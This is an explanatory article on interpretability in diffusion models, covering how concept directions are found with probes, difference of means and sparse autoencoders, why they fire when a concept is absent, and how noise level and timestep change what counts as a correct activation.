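# Spurious concept activations in diffusion models and how to tell them from correct ones

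## Diffusion models, concept directions and the meaning of a spurious activation

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX use this process to produce an image that fits a user's prompt more or less well. To study the process, researchers look at the network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. A popular method is to find a direction in the space of those numbers that stands for a recognisable concept, such as "dog" or "red". When the activations point strongly along the "dog" direction, researchers infer that the network is representing a dog.

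That inference can fail. A *spurious activation* is a high reading on a concept direction when the concept is absent. It is easy to tell whether a concept is absent from a photograph, but much harder when the image is still mostly noise.

### From noise to image

To train a diffusion model, developers take a real image x₀, draw random noise ε of the same size, and mix the two. In the version that Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, adopted, the mixture lies on a straight line between image and noise:

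xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

Here t is the timestep, which ranges from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (pure noise). Generation runs from t = 1 down to t = 0, so the "early" steps are the noisy ones, with large t.

The network at the core of the model, the *denoiser*, receives xₜ, t and the prompt, and estimates the noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, trained theirs to minimise the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖², the squared difference between the added noise ε and the denoiser's estimate ε_θ. An estimate of the noise also gives an estimate of the clean image x₀, because x₀ can be calculated from xₜ and the noise. Many newer models instead estimate the "velocity", ε − x₀. Subtracting t times the estimated velocity from xₜ gives an estimate of the clean image.

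The denoiser cannot recover the exact original, because many clean images could have produced the same noisy input. Under a squared-error loss its best answer is the average of all of them, each weighted by its probability. This average is the *predicted clean image*, or posterior mean. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, connect it to the distribution of noisy images through a result known as Tweedie's formula. If the noisy input is x̃ = αx₀ + σε, then

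α · E[x₀ | x̃] = x̃ + σ² ∇ log p(x̃)

The term ∇ log p(x̃) is the "score" of the noisy distribution, which is unrelated to the activation scores that measure concepts. It points in the direction that increases the noisy image's probability fastest. Adding σ² times the score to the noisy image gives α times the average of all plausible originals. The score equals the expected noise divided by −σ, so a denoiser that estimates noise well has also learned the score.

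A one-pixel example shows this averaging. Suppose a pixel has the value +1 when a book covers it and −1 when no book does, each half of the time. If the noisy value is 0.5 and α = 1, the predicted clean value is tanh(0.5/σ²). Under heavy noise (σ = 3), this is about 0.06, almost exactly between book and no book. Under light noise (σ = 0.5), it is about 0.96. No real image in this example has a pixel value of 0.06. The denoiser predicts it by averaging over the two possible values when the noise is too heavy to determine which is correct.

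To generate an image, the sampling program starts with pure noise, runs the denoiser, moves the image a small way toward the denoiser's estimate, and repeats. Thirty steps is typical, though developers have reduced this to a single step for some models. The image's coarse layout settles before its fine detail. Rombach and colleagues ran the whole process on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder expands into pixels at the end, and Esser and colleagues did the same.

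### Two kinds of denoiser

How the prompt gets into the denoiser matters for anyone reading its activations. Two designs account for most of the research.

The older one is the U-Net, a mainly convolutional network that shrinks the image to a coarse grid and then expands it again. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, the text enters through cross-attention. Each position in the image grid produces a query, and each piece of the encoded prompt produces a key and a value. The match between a query and a key sets a weight, and the image position receives the weighted sum of the values:

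Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Information flows one way here. The text alters the image activations, and the image never alters the text encoding.

Esser and colleagues replaced this with the multimodal diffusion transformer, or MM-DiT. It cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token, as a language model does with pieces of words. Text tokens and image tokens have separate weights, but the network joins the two sequences for attention, so every token can receive information from every other. *SeFi-Image* (2026) describes a recent variant that keeps the two streams apart in its first blocks and then runs them through shared layers.

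In an MM-DiT, the vector for the word "book" changes as the image changes. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) used this in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* to detect from the text tokens whether the object appeared in the image. Detection was close to chance in the early layers, presumably because the text tokens had not yet absorbed much from the image tokens, but it was good in the middle layers.

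*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey that compares ten technical reports from April 2025 to April 2026, finds that MM-DiT and its hybrids dominate and that the U-Net is "effectively retired at the frontier". Much of the interpretability research on concept directions still uses U-Nets such as Stable Diffusion v1.5. Findings about image activations in a U-Net may not hold in a model where image and text representations update each other at every layer.

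### Concept directions and how researchers find them

Take one token, at one layer and one timestep, and write its activation as a vector z. A *concept direction* v is a vector in the same space that researchers take to stand for a concept. The *activation score* is the dot product of the two:

s = z · v

The score is calculated by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the results. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition, with positive scores indicating alignment with the concept. An image has many tokens, so each concept yields a map of scores, one for each patch.

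The simplest way to get v is to take the difference in mean activations between cases where the concept is present and cases where it is absent. Baek and colleagues did this for objects in FLUX.1-Dev. They subtracted the "present" mean from the "missing" mean, so their direction points toward omission. Reversing its sign gives a direction for presence.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the same labelled examples. It computes w · z + b and converts the result into a probability that the concept is present, and its weights w serve as the concept direction. Baek and colleagues trained a probe on each of the 1,368 attention heads in FLUX.1-Dev (the units that carry out attention in parallel within each layer), and the best probe correctly predicted whether the object was in the image in 91.0% of cases. However, *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that probe directions often classify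 well while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept.

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, usually far larger than the number of entries in z. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, used SAEs with this encoder and decoder on a U-Net:

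a = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(z − b_pre) + b_enc))

ẑ = W_dec a + b_pre

The encoder turns z into a long list of non-negative values a. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. The decoder then rebuilds z as a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec. Each learned direction, together with its activation value, is a *latent*. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖z − ẑ‖² plus a term that discourages latents from going permanently unused. In the older form that *CASL* (2026) uses, there is no TopK rule, and the loss itself keeps the list sparse:

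L = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The second term charges a price for every unit of activation, and λ sets the price.

Each latent has two vectors. A row of W_enc determines when it activates, and a column of W_dec determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers usually treat the column as the concept direction, but the row and column need not match. A latent's activation is also not quite a dot product, because TopK can set it to zero when k other latents have larger values, even if its own input has barely changed.

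Since the SAE learns without labels, someone has to name its latents after training. Cassano and colleagues rank latents by how much more strongly they activate, on average, when the concept is present than when it is absent. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects the 64 image patches that most activate each latent, each from a different image. It then uses an image-text matching model to find the latent whose patches best fit a description such as "red dress". A name based on the 64 strongest patches is evidence of what strong activations mean, but much weaker evidence of what moderate ones mean, and many doubtful detections are moderate activations.

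Researchers can test what a direction does by steering or ablation. Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of v from the activations during a run, to change or observe what the network does. Ablation removes the activations' component along v. If v has length one, this means replacing z with z − (z · v)v.

### Four cases

With a score on one side and the concept on the other, there are four possibilities.

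| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| High score | Correct detection | Spurious activation |
| Low score | Missed concept | Correct rejection |

Goldberg and colleagues give an example of both correct and incorrect concept scores, though it comes from a vision-language model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, rather than a diffusion model. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the "Animal" direction correctly scores high on the dog. The "Person" direction also scores fairly high on that region, though no person is there. Many tokens on the car score no higher on "Car" than the background does.

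Calling a score "high" requires a cut-off, and raising the cut-off reduces spurious activations but misses more tokens that belong to the concept. On OpenSurfaces, an image dataset with labelled surfaces, Goldberg and colleagues set the cut-off at the score that only 2% of concept-free tokens exceed. Even at the layer where separation was best, this cut-off missed about 60% of the tokens that belonged to the concept. Part of the problem is overlap between directions, which arises when a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions (superposition).

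The table also assumes that a high score should mean a concept is present, but some units encode absence. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. Its example comes from a classifier of dog breeds, where the lack of other breeds' snouts raises the evidence for "Irish setter". Such a neuron receives a negative connection from the units that detect the snout and positive input from another source. A researcher who labelled it "snout" because snouts affect its activation would count many spurious activations on snoutless images, when the error would be in the label and the neuron would be working properly. The omission direction of Baek and colleagues is similar, since a high score on it means that the object is missing.

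### Absent from what?

Anyone can see that the photograph of the dog contains no person, but in a diffusion run there are three places to check for a concept, and the results can differ.

An activation may count as spurious because its concept is absent from the prompt. This standard is the easiest to check, because the text is fixed before the run begins, but the prompt is a poor guide to what the picture contains. In tests by Baek and colleagues, the unmodified FLUX.1-Dev scored 0.81 on prompts that asked for two objects and 0.18 on prompts that asked for six. Models also add things the prompt doesn't mention, such as a table in a kitchen.

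The concept may be absent from the current input, the noisy image xₜ that the denoiser is processing. When xₜ is close to pure noise, no one can see a book in it, so researchers generally check whether a book is visible in the predicted clean image at that step.

An activation may also be called spurious if the concept is absent from the finished image. A person or an object detector can check this fairly reliably. But the activation occurs before the image is finished, so this standard depends on what happens later in the generation process.

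Baek and colleagues follow one run with the prompt "a photo of a car and a book". In the predicted clean image, the book begins to emerge at the fourth step and the car at the fifth. The probes' probabilities for the two objects start to rise at the same steps. Now imagine a different "book" direction, one that already scores high at the second step. By the standard of the prompt the activation is correct, since the user asked for a book. By the standard of the current input it is spurious, because the predicted clean image has no book in it. By the standard of the finished image it is correct again. A few variations on the run give other patterns:

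| When "book" scores high | By the prompt | By the current input | By the finished image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second step; the book emerges at the fourth | Correct | Spurious | Correct |
| Second step; the requested book never appears | Correct | Spurious | Spurious |
| Middle step; a book is visible but later disappears | Correct | Correct | Spurious |
| Late step; an unrequested book is on the desk | Spurious | Correct | Correct |

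How often the last two standards disagree depends on the timestep. Baek and colleagues labelled the predicted clean image at each step and compared those labels with labels for the finished image. The proportion that agreed was 0.409 in the early steps, 0.965 in the middle steps and 1.000 in the late steps. The choice of standard therefore matters little late in a run, but early on it can determine whether most high scores count as correct or spurious.

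Difference-of-means directions and probes both start from labelled examples, so the choice of what counts as a concept's absence also affects them before anyone measures an error rate. Baek and colleagues labelled steps by the finished image, so they left the early steps out of their training data. Otherwise, a step with no visible book would have been labelled "present" whenever a book appeared later, and the probe might have learned to predict books instead of detecting them.

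Which of the three standards is right depends on what the activation is taken to mean: that the network is handling a request for a book, that the image in progress contains a book, or that the finished picture will contain one. A high score at the second step could support the first and third claims but not the second. A published rate of spurious activations therefore means little unless readers know which claim was tested.

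### Errors inside and errors in the picture

Papers on diffusion models mostly use "hallucination" to mean an *output hallucination*, an error visible in the finished image, rather than a spurious concept activation. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026) study structural hallucinations, such as hands with more than five fingers. These images match the statistics of the training data but break the rules of hand anatomy. The researchers note that hallucinations have no formal definition and are identified by human perception, so they had people label 128 generated hands as correct or hallucinated.

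An image can be wrong without any spurious activation. If a hand has six fingers, a "finger" direction may score high on all six, and each activation is correct because each finger is there. The same can happen when the model omits a requested object. The probes of Baek and colleagues gave much lower probabilities of presence to requested objects that never appeared than to objects that did. Those low probabilities were correct because the objects were missing from the image, even though the prompt had asked for them.

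Spurious activations can also leave the image unchanged, because a direction may score high on a patch while later layers make little use of it. Xu and colleagues warn that interpreting an SAE latent does not establish whether it can control generation, and Cassano and colleagues found that latents which locate objects reliably often produce visible artefacts when used for steering. Since a latent can detect a concept correctly without giving good control over it, there is little reason to expect every spurious activation to cause a visible flaw. Checking finished images for mistakes is therefore a poor way to tell whether a concept direction can be trusted.

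## Why a concept direction activates when its concept is absent

A "dog" direction can score high on an image with no dog for at least four reasons. Other concepts can raise the score because their directions overlap with the dog direction (interference). The direction may also encode something that usually appears alongside dogs, such as a leash (co-occurrence). The procedure that produced the direction may have biased it away from the concept. Or researchers may have given the label "dog" to a direction that reliably responds to something else. In diffusion models, a high score at a noisy step need not be an error, because the denoiser may be predicting a dog that is not yet visible.

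The cause matters because the remedies differ. For example, raising the cut-off removes many false scores from interference, but it can't correct a wrong label.

| Cause | Where the false scores turn up | What reduces them |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Inputs with many other concepts active at once | A higher cut-off, at the price of more missed concepts |
| Co-occurrence | Inputs that contain the concept's usual companion | Labelled examples that show the companion without the concept |
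| Poor estimate | Inputs that differ from the labelled examples in some unrelated way; for an SAE, inputs with a correlated concept | Another estimation method, or another sparsity setting |
| Wrong label | One consistent kind of input | A new label |

### Interference from overlapping directions

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, so directions overlap when a network stores more than d of them, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this with tiny networks that compress a list of numbers, called features, through a narrow layer and then rebuild the list. With five features and a two-dimensional layer, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually active. When the features were rarely active, it stored all five at overlapping angles, because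 rare features seldom interfere with one another.

The disturbance is easy to write down. If an activation z is a sum of concept directions of length one, z = Σ aᵢvᵢ, then the score for concept j is

s_j = z · v_j = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vᵢ · v_j)

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) use this decomposition in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. The first term is the concept's own strength. The sum is the interference from every other active concept, each contributing its strength times its overlap with v_j.

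Take a two-dimensional layer that stores "dog", "cup", "tree", "car" and "hat", in that order, 72 degrees apart around a circle. The neighbours of "dog" are "cup" and "hat", and each overlaps with it by cos 72° = 0.309. "Tree" and "car" lie 144 degrees away, so their overlap is −0.809. To filter out weak false scores, the read-out adds a bias of −0.35 and applies a ReLU. If every active concept has strength 1, the "dog" read-out behaves as follows:

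| Active concepts | Score | Output after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.309 | 0 |
| Cup and hat | 0.618 | 0.268 |
| Dog | 1 | 0.65 |
| Dog and tree | 0.191 | 0 |
| Dog, tree and car | −0.618 | 0 |

The filter suppresses the false "dog" output when one neighbour is active, but two active neighbours together leave a false output of 0.268. A real dog produces an output of 0.65 on its own, but no output when one or both of the opposite concepts are active.

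The false "dog" activation is also harder to remove than it appears from the table. The "cup" and "hat" directions add up to exactly 0.618 times the "dog" direction, so a cup and a hat together produce the same two numbers as a faint dog. No probe or cut-off can tell the two cases apart from those numbers. A bias of −0.62 would remove the false activation, but also the correct activation for any dog weaker than 0.62. Such exact coincidences should be rarer in real layers, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, although those layers also store many more concepts.

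Interference causes false activations more often when more concepts are active together. If each of the five concepts is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, about 4.5% of the positive "dog" outputs are false. If each is present in 30% of inputs, the share rises to about 13%. False activations are therefore more likely in a crowded street scene than in a portrait against a plain wall.

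The formula also gives a way to recognise interference. If researchers know the other directions and their strengths, they can calculate the sum and compare it with the score. If the sum accounts for the whole score, the concept's own strength is about zero. But researchers have to find those other directions first, usually with an SAE, and SAEs do worse as superposition increases, so the calculation is less reliable where interference is likely to be worse. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features. Ordinary training recovered none of the features. With an improved method called feature anchoring, SAEs recovered 85.5% of them when there were 1.30 features per dimension, but only 30.6% at 1.56.

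### Interference weights and a test with two training runs

Overlap affects the connections between concepts as well as their storage. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then rebuild them, with each feature active in 2% of inputs. Each network computes

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W compresses the features, and its transpose Wᵀ expands them again. Their product U = WᵀW is a 100-by-100 table in which the entry U_ij is how strongly feature j contributes to the output for feature i. In the five-concept example, the entry from "cup" to "dog" is 0.309. A cup is not evidence of a dog, and the connection exists only because the space has too few dimensions for all the concept directions to be perpendicular. Olah and colleagues call such connections *interference weights*.

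They give two definitions. The first compares the learned weights with ideal ones, roughly those that the network would have if it could store every feature separately:

observed weights = ideal weights + interference weights

For a network that only has to copy its input, the ideal table has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Under the second definition, researchers set one weight to zero and measure the change in the network's loss, ΔL(U_ij). The weight is real if the loss rises and interference if it falls or stays the same. The two definitions can give different results for the same weight. For example, a diagonal weight of 0.9 contains −0.1 of interference under the first definition, because the ideal value is 1, but counts as real under the second. Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply to large networks, because the number of weights to check grows with the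 square of the number of features.

Olah and colleagues then trained a second network from a different random seed and plotted its weights against those of the first. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In networks trained for longer, the real weights agreed perfectly. The interference weights were more structured but still did not agree.

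This suggests testing a concept direction by finding the "dog" direction in two networks that differ only in their seeds, giving both the same images without dogs, and comparing the scores. A false activation that appears in only one network is probably interference. Comparing the direction vectors themselves would not work, because networks with different seeds can store the same features in different arrangements (*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, 2025).

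The evidence for such a test is thin. Olah and colleagues call their note "very preliminary" and ask readers to hold its claims with low confidence. Later work supports the basic phenomenon. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reproduced the toy model and reached a lower loss than the intact network by removing the weights its method ranked lowest. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a clear case outside a toy model. In their one-layer language model, the largest direct weight from the word fragment "IN" favours "utions" as the next fragment. That sequence never occurs in the training data, so the weight only makes predictions worse. They also found helpful and harmful weights at every size, so a large weight is not good evidence of a meaningful connection.

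Agreement between seeds is harder to interpret than disagreement, because two matching scores are weak evidence that an activation is correct. In image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues found that the overlaps between class directions were similar across seeds, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 on four datasets. This is probably because the classes share visual features. The "cat" direction ends up near the "dog" direction in every run, so an image of a cat may produce the same false "dog" score in both networks. Co-occurrence errors should also appear in both networks, because both learn from the same images.

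A mismatch can also mislead if the directions come from SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compared SAEs trained from different seeds, counting two latents as a match if the cosine similarity between their decoder columns exceeded 0.9. After about 200 million training activations, only 19.8% of latents had a match, though the share was still rising. Some disagreement therefore comes from the SAE rather than the network under study. Also, few groups could afford to train a large diffusion model twice for this test.

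### Evidence from adversarial examples

A sensible cut-off can remove slight interference, but research on adversarial examples shows that interference can be large enough to change a network's output. An adversarial example is an input with a change too small for people to notice that makes a network give a wrong answer. An attacker can exploit the overlap between concepts by changing many of them slightly at once. Each change adds little to the target concept's score, but together they can raise it above the cut-off.

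In *Toy Models of Superposition*, vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this with networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. As they varied how often the features occurred, vulnerability rose along with superposition. When they trained networks on attacked inputs to make them more robust, superposition fell, so superposition and vulnerability seem to affect each other.

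Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated the toy experiment to see what the robust networks had lost. The robust networks stored fewer features, and the missing ones tended to have the most harmful overlaps. The remaining features tended to lie opposite one another, which protects against false activations because one active feature lowers the other's score. This can still cause a concept to be missed, as happened when "tree" lowered the score for "dog" in the example above.

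Stevinson and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly. For a small linear network, they derived the most effective attack from the overlaps between class directions alone, then ran a standard attack algorithm for comparison. The predicted and discovered attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with roughly zero for random directions. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes and the class directions no longer overlapped, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

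Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a type of image classifier, on a ten-class dataset. When the ten classes had to share two dimensions, the pattern predicted from the overlaps correlated 0.89 with the actual attacks. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, though other weaknesses can too.

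The evidence from ordinary networks is less direct because researchers can't yet control superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis counted active SAE latents in ResNet18, an image classifier. At the last stage, clean images activated 126 latents on average, and images altered by a strong attack activated 351. A weaker, one-step attack raised the count only to 128. An unusually high number of active latents is a reason to suspect interference, but a normal number doesn't rule it out.

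Attackers search for combinations of concepts that natural images rarely contain, so none of these figures estimates how often interference causes false scores on normal images. But a direction that works well on ordinary test images may still fail on unusual ones.

### The concept's usual company

Some false scores come from correlations in the training data rather than from lack of space. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes the well-known problem that plasters in photographs of skin lesions appear mostly beside benign ones, so classifiers learn to treat a plaster as a sign that a lesion is benign. Similarly, networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays learned to recognise which hospital system had taken the image, because the disease was more common in some hospitals than others.

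A concept direction can make the same mistake even if the network keeps the two things apart. Consider a difference-of-means direction for "dog". If a lead appears in 70% of the dog images and 10% of the others, and nothing else differs, the result is

v = v_dog + (0.7 − 0.1) v_lead

Suppose the dog and lead directions are perpendicular and have length one, so they don't interfere. A dog alone then scores 1, a dog on a lead scores 1.6, and a lead alone scores 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, every lead counts as a dog. More images from the same source won't help, because the percentages of dog and non-dog images that contain leads stay the same. The error goes away only if those percentages are equal.

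When co-occurrence causes a direction's errors, they cluster on images of the companion, the thing that often appears with the concept. To check for this, researchers need images of the companion without the concept and images of the concept without the companion. Both can be scarce in a diffusion model's output, because the model tends to generate things together if they appeared together in its training data. A test on unselected generated images may therefore include so few images of the companion alone that the direction looks accurate.

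If the false scores persist after researchers balance the examples, the network itself may link the two concepts. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) explains one way this can happen. When concepts often appear together, a network can arrange their directions so that the overlap strengthens correct scores instead of adding noise. A lead would then help the network register a dog. The benefit depends on the correlations in the training data, so a lead with no dog would still raise the "dog" score. In that case, interference and co-occurrence are the same error, and better labelled examples can't fully remove it.

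### Badly estimated directions

A probe is trained to separate two groups of activations, and the weights that separate them best may not point along the concept. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, attribute this to *distractors*, which are anything in the activations that varies independently of the concept.

For example, suppose each activation has two numbers, and the concept adds 1 to the first. Brightness, the distractor, adds the same random amount to both numbers, with a variance of 1, and each number also has independent noise with a variance of 0.1. The true concept direction is (1, 0), but the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1.1, −1) because it uses the second number to estimate the brightness and subtracts it from the first. This works well on the training data, but the classifier's direction is about 42 degrees from the true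 one.

If the second number drops by 1 for a reason other than brightness in an input without the concept, the probe's score rises by 1, almost as much as the 1.1 the concept would add. The probe learned to use the second number to correct for brightness, and it applies that correction even when brightness has not changed.

The difference between the group means avoids this tilt if brightness is equally common in both groups, because brightness then averages out. In this example it gives exactly (1, 0). Pahde and colleagues compared the two methods on an image classifier, using three datasets to which they had added known concepts, such as a timestamp on skin photographs. At every convolutional layer, the difference of means lay closer to the true concept direction, but the probe better distinguished images that contained the concept from those that didn't.

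These two results are compatible because a direction can point the right way and still be the poorer detector. In the example, a bright image without the concept scores high on (1, 0), since brightness also raises the first number. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend the difference of means where the direction itself matters, and suggest that a classifier may be preferable for deciding whether a concept is present. Their method also does not prevent false activations caused by leads, because it removes distractors that are unrelated to the concept, and leads are related to dogs.

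A poorly estimated probe direction tends to work on new examples from the same source as its training data but fail on images with different lighting, style or framing. A large angle between the probe's direction and the difference of means for the same labelled data is another warning sign, although the angle alone doesn't show which direction will produce fewer false detections.

SAEs don't depend on labelled examples, but a poor choice of L0, the number of latents that may be active at once (k in the TopK rule), can spoil their latents. Researchers have often treated L0 as a free choice between a simpler description at lower values and a more accurate reconstruction at higher ones. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that an L0 below the true number of active concepts makes an SAE mix correlated concepts.

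Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's first experiment has five features, each active 40% of the time, so two are active on average. The features are perpendicular and the space has 20 dimensions, which rules out superposition. One feature, f₀, tends to appear with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. An SAE with L0 = 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct answer and trained it with L0 = 1.8. Training moved it away from that answer, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of f₀ but none of one another.

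One of those decoder columns, used as a concept direction, would give a positive score whenever f₀ was active, whether or not the named feature was present. When the researchers reversed the correlation, so that f₀ tended to be absent when the others were present, the latents picked up a negative component of f₀. The presence of f₀ would then lower the scores for the other features and could make those features seem absent.

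When the SAE has too few active latents to describe everything in the input, training favors mixing concepts, because adding to each latent a little of a concept that often occurs with its own reduces the average error. In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited the SAE to five active latents. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions and the same limit, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would mean rejecting the correct one.

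Overlap between the decoder columns is a useful sign that L0 is set wrong, because latents become more alike as they absorb pieces of the same concepts. The average absolute cosine similarity between columns was lowest at the true L0 of 11 and rose on either side. In SAEs trained on two language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and the latents were most useful for classification at around that value. Many published SAEs for language models use an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso caution that the overlap curve can be nearly flat over a wide range, so it is better for detecting an L0 that is much too low than for finding the best one. It's also unclear how far the figure of 200 applies to image models, where each token describes a small patch.

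### Correct activations with the wrong label

Sometimes the only error is in the direction's label. For example, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Into the Rabbit Hull*) trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on the activations of DINOv2, a non-generative vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. They then looked for the latents that mattered most for recognising each kind of object. For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the top three latents was active almost everywhere in the image except on the animal.

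Fel and colleagues describe "Elsewhere" concepts, latents that activate outside an object but only in images that contain it. When they masked the rabbit in an image, the activation disappeared from the background, even though the background was still there. On a heatmap, such a latent looks like a background detector, so a researcher might call it "grass" and wrongly conclude that the model recognises rabbits by their surroundings.

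Almost all the patches where such a latent fires show no rabbit, but it correctly indicates that there is a rabbit somewhere in the image. The heatmap is misleading because viewers assume that an activation describes the patch where it occurs. That assumption needs testing because attention moves information between patches.

Other latents in DINOv2 are easy to mislabel in a similar way. Three are active across the whole dataset and encode whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. The strongest examples of the "bottom" latent could easily show floors or lawns. If it were labeled "floor" on that basis, its activations on every image without a floor would seem false. Hundreds more latents are active only on register tokens, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch. Some of these latents track properties of the whole scene, such as lighting or motion blur.

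When a direction has the wrong label, its apparent errors usually share an obvious property and recur across many images, and a new label turns most of them into correct detections. Errors from interference are more scattered because they depend on which other concepts happen to be active. A plausible new label isn't proof of mislabeling, since researchers can find latents that look meaningful even in networks with random weights. The masking experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the object and left the supposed background alone.

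The DINOv2 results also show how hard it can be to tell a wrong label from a badly estimated direction. Fel and colleagues allowed only eight active latents per token and found that the decoder columns overlapped more than random directions would. They interpret the overlap as real structure in the model's representation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found greater overlap when L0 was too low, so some of these latents may instead be mixtures of correlated concepts. Retraining the SAE with more active latents would help decide between these explanations. If a latent then split into simpler parts, it would have been a mixture, and relabeling it would not have made it a reliable detector of one concept.

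## Deciding what counts as correct at each step of denoising

False activations from interference, co-occurrence, poor estimates or wrong labels all involve a flaw in the network, the direction or the label. A diffusion model can also produce false activations without such a flaw. Under heavy noise, the denoiser has to estimate which concepts are likely, and even a good estimate will sometimes favour a concept that the clean image lacks.

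### Good guesses that are false

The earlier one-pixel example, with equally likely clean values of +1 (concept present) and −1 (absent), shows how this happens. Given the noisy value y = x₀ + σε, the probability of the concept is

P(concept | y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2y/σ²))

Suppose the concept is absent and the noise happens to push the value up by one standard deviation, to −1 + σ.

| Noise level σ | Noisy value y | Probability of the concept | Predicted clean value |
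|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.018 | −0.96 |

At σ = 2, the noisy input makes a concept that is absent from the image more likely than not. The denoiser should still give the concept a probability of 0.62, because 62% of all inputs with this noisy value contain it and nothing in the input separates them from the other 38%. Probabilities that match the real frequencies in this way are *calibrated*. An activation that tracked this probability would be calibrated but still false of this particular image. At σ = 0.5, an equally unlucky draw of noise leaves the probability at 0.018, and the false activation disappears.

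Training favors the false guess of 0.24 because it gives a lower average squared error over all inputs with a noisy value of 1. Answering −1 for all of those inputs would be exactly right for this image, but the average squared error would be 2.49, compared with 0.94 for answering 0.24. A denoiser that never registered an absent concept under heavy noise would therefore be less accurate on average.

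This also limits how well any detector can do. At σ = 2, the best rule is to report the concept whenever its probability exceeds 0.5, and that rule gives a false report on 31% of the inputs without the concept. The rate falls to 16% at σ = 1 and 2.3% at σ = 0.5. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 at σ = 2 reduces false reports to 0.35%, but the detector then misses about 96% of the concepts that are present. A detector with a 31% false-positive rate could therefore be optimal at one timestep and bad at another.

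The prompt also changes the odds. If the prompt makes the concept 95% likely before the denoiser processes any pixels, the same noisy value of 1 raises the probability to 97%. If the prompt makes it 5% likely, the probability rises only to 8%. When the prompt requests a book, a strong "book" activation at the start of the run may come almost entirely from the prompt.

The activation score of a concept direction in a real network doesn't necessarily track the probability that the concept is present. Researchers can check this by adding noise to labelled photographs, grouping them by score at each timestep, and counting how often the concept is present in each group. If a dog probe gives a probability of 0.6 to a group in which only 20% of the photographs contain a dog, noise alone doesn't explain its false activations.

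### Restoration and generation

That check relies on a photograph that existed before anyone added noise. The same is true of *restoration*, in which a network recovers a clean image from a degraded one, such as a grainy microscope picture. *Generation* starts from random noise, so there is no original image to check against.

The difference changes what the early guess does. Suppose a generation run reaches a noisy value of 1 at σ = 2, the same input as before. A simple sampling program keeps the denoiser's predicted clean value x̂ and shrinks the remaining noise:

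y_new = x̂ + (σ_new/σ)(y − x̂)

As σ falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5, the probability of the concept rises from 0.62 to 0.78 to 0.99, and the finished value at σ = 0 is 0.98. If a researcher instead forces the predicted clean value to −1 for the first two steps, the noisy value falls to 0 and then to −0.5, the probability drops to 0.018, and the finished value is −0.96. The early guess helped produce the concept in the first run, whereas in restoration the clean value was −1 whatever the denoiser predicted.

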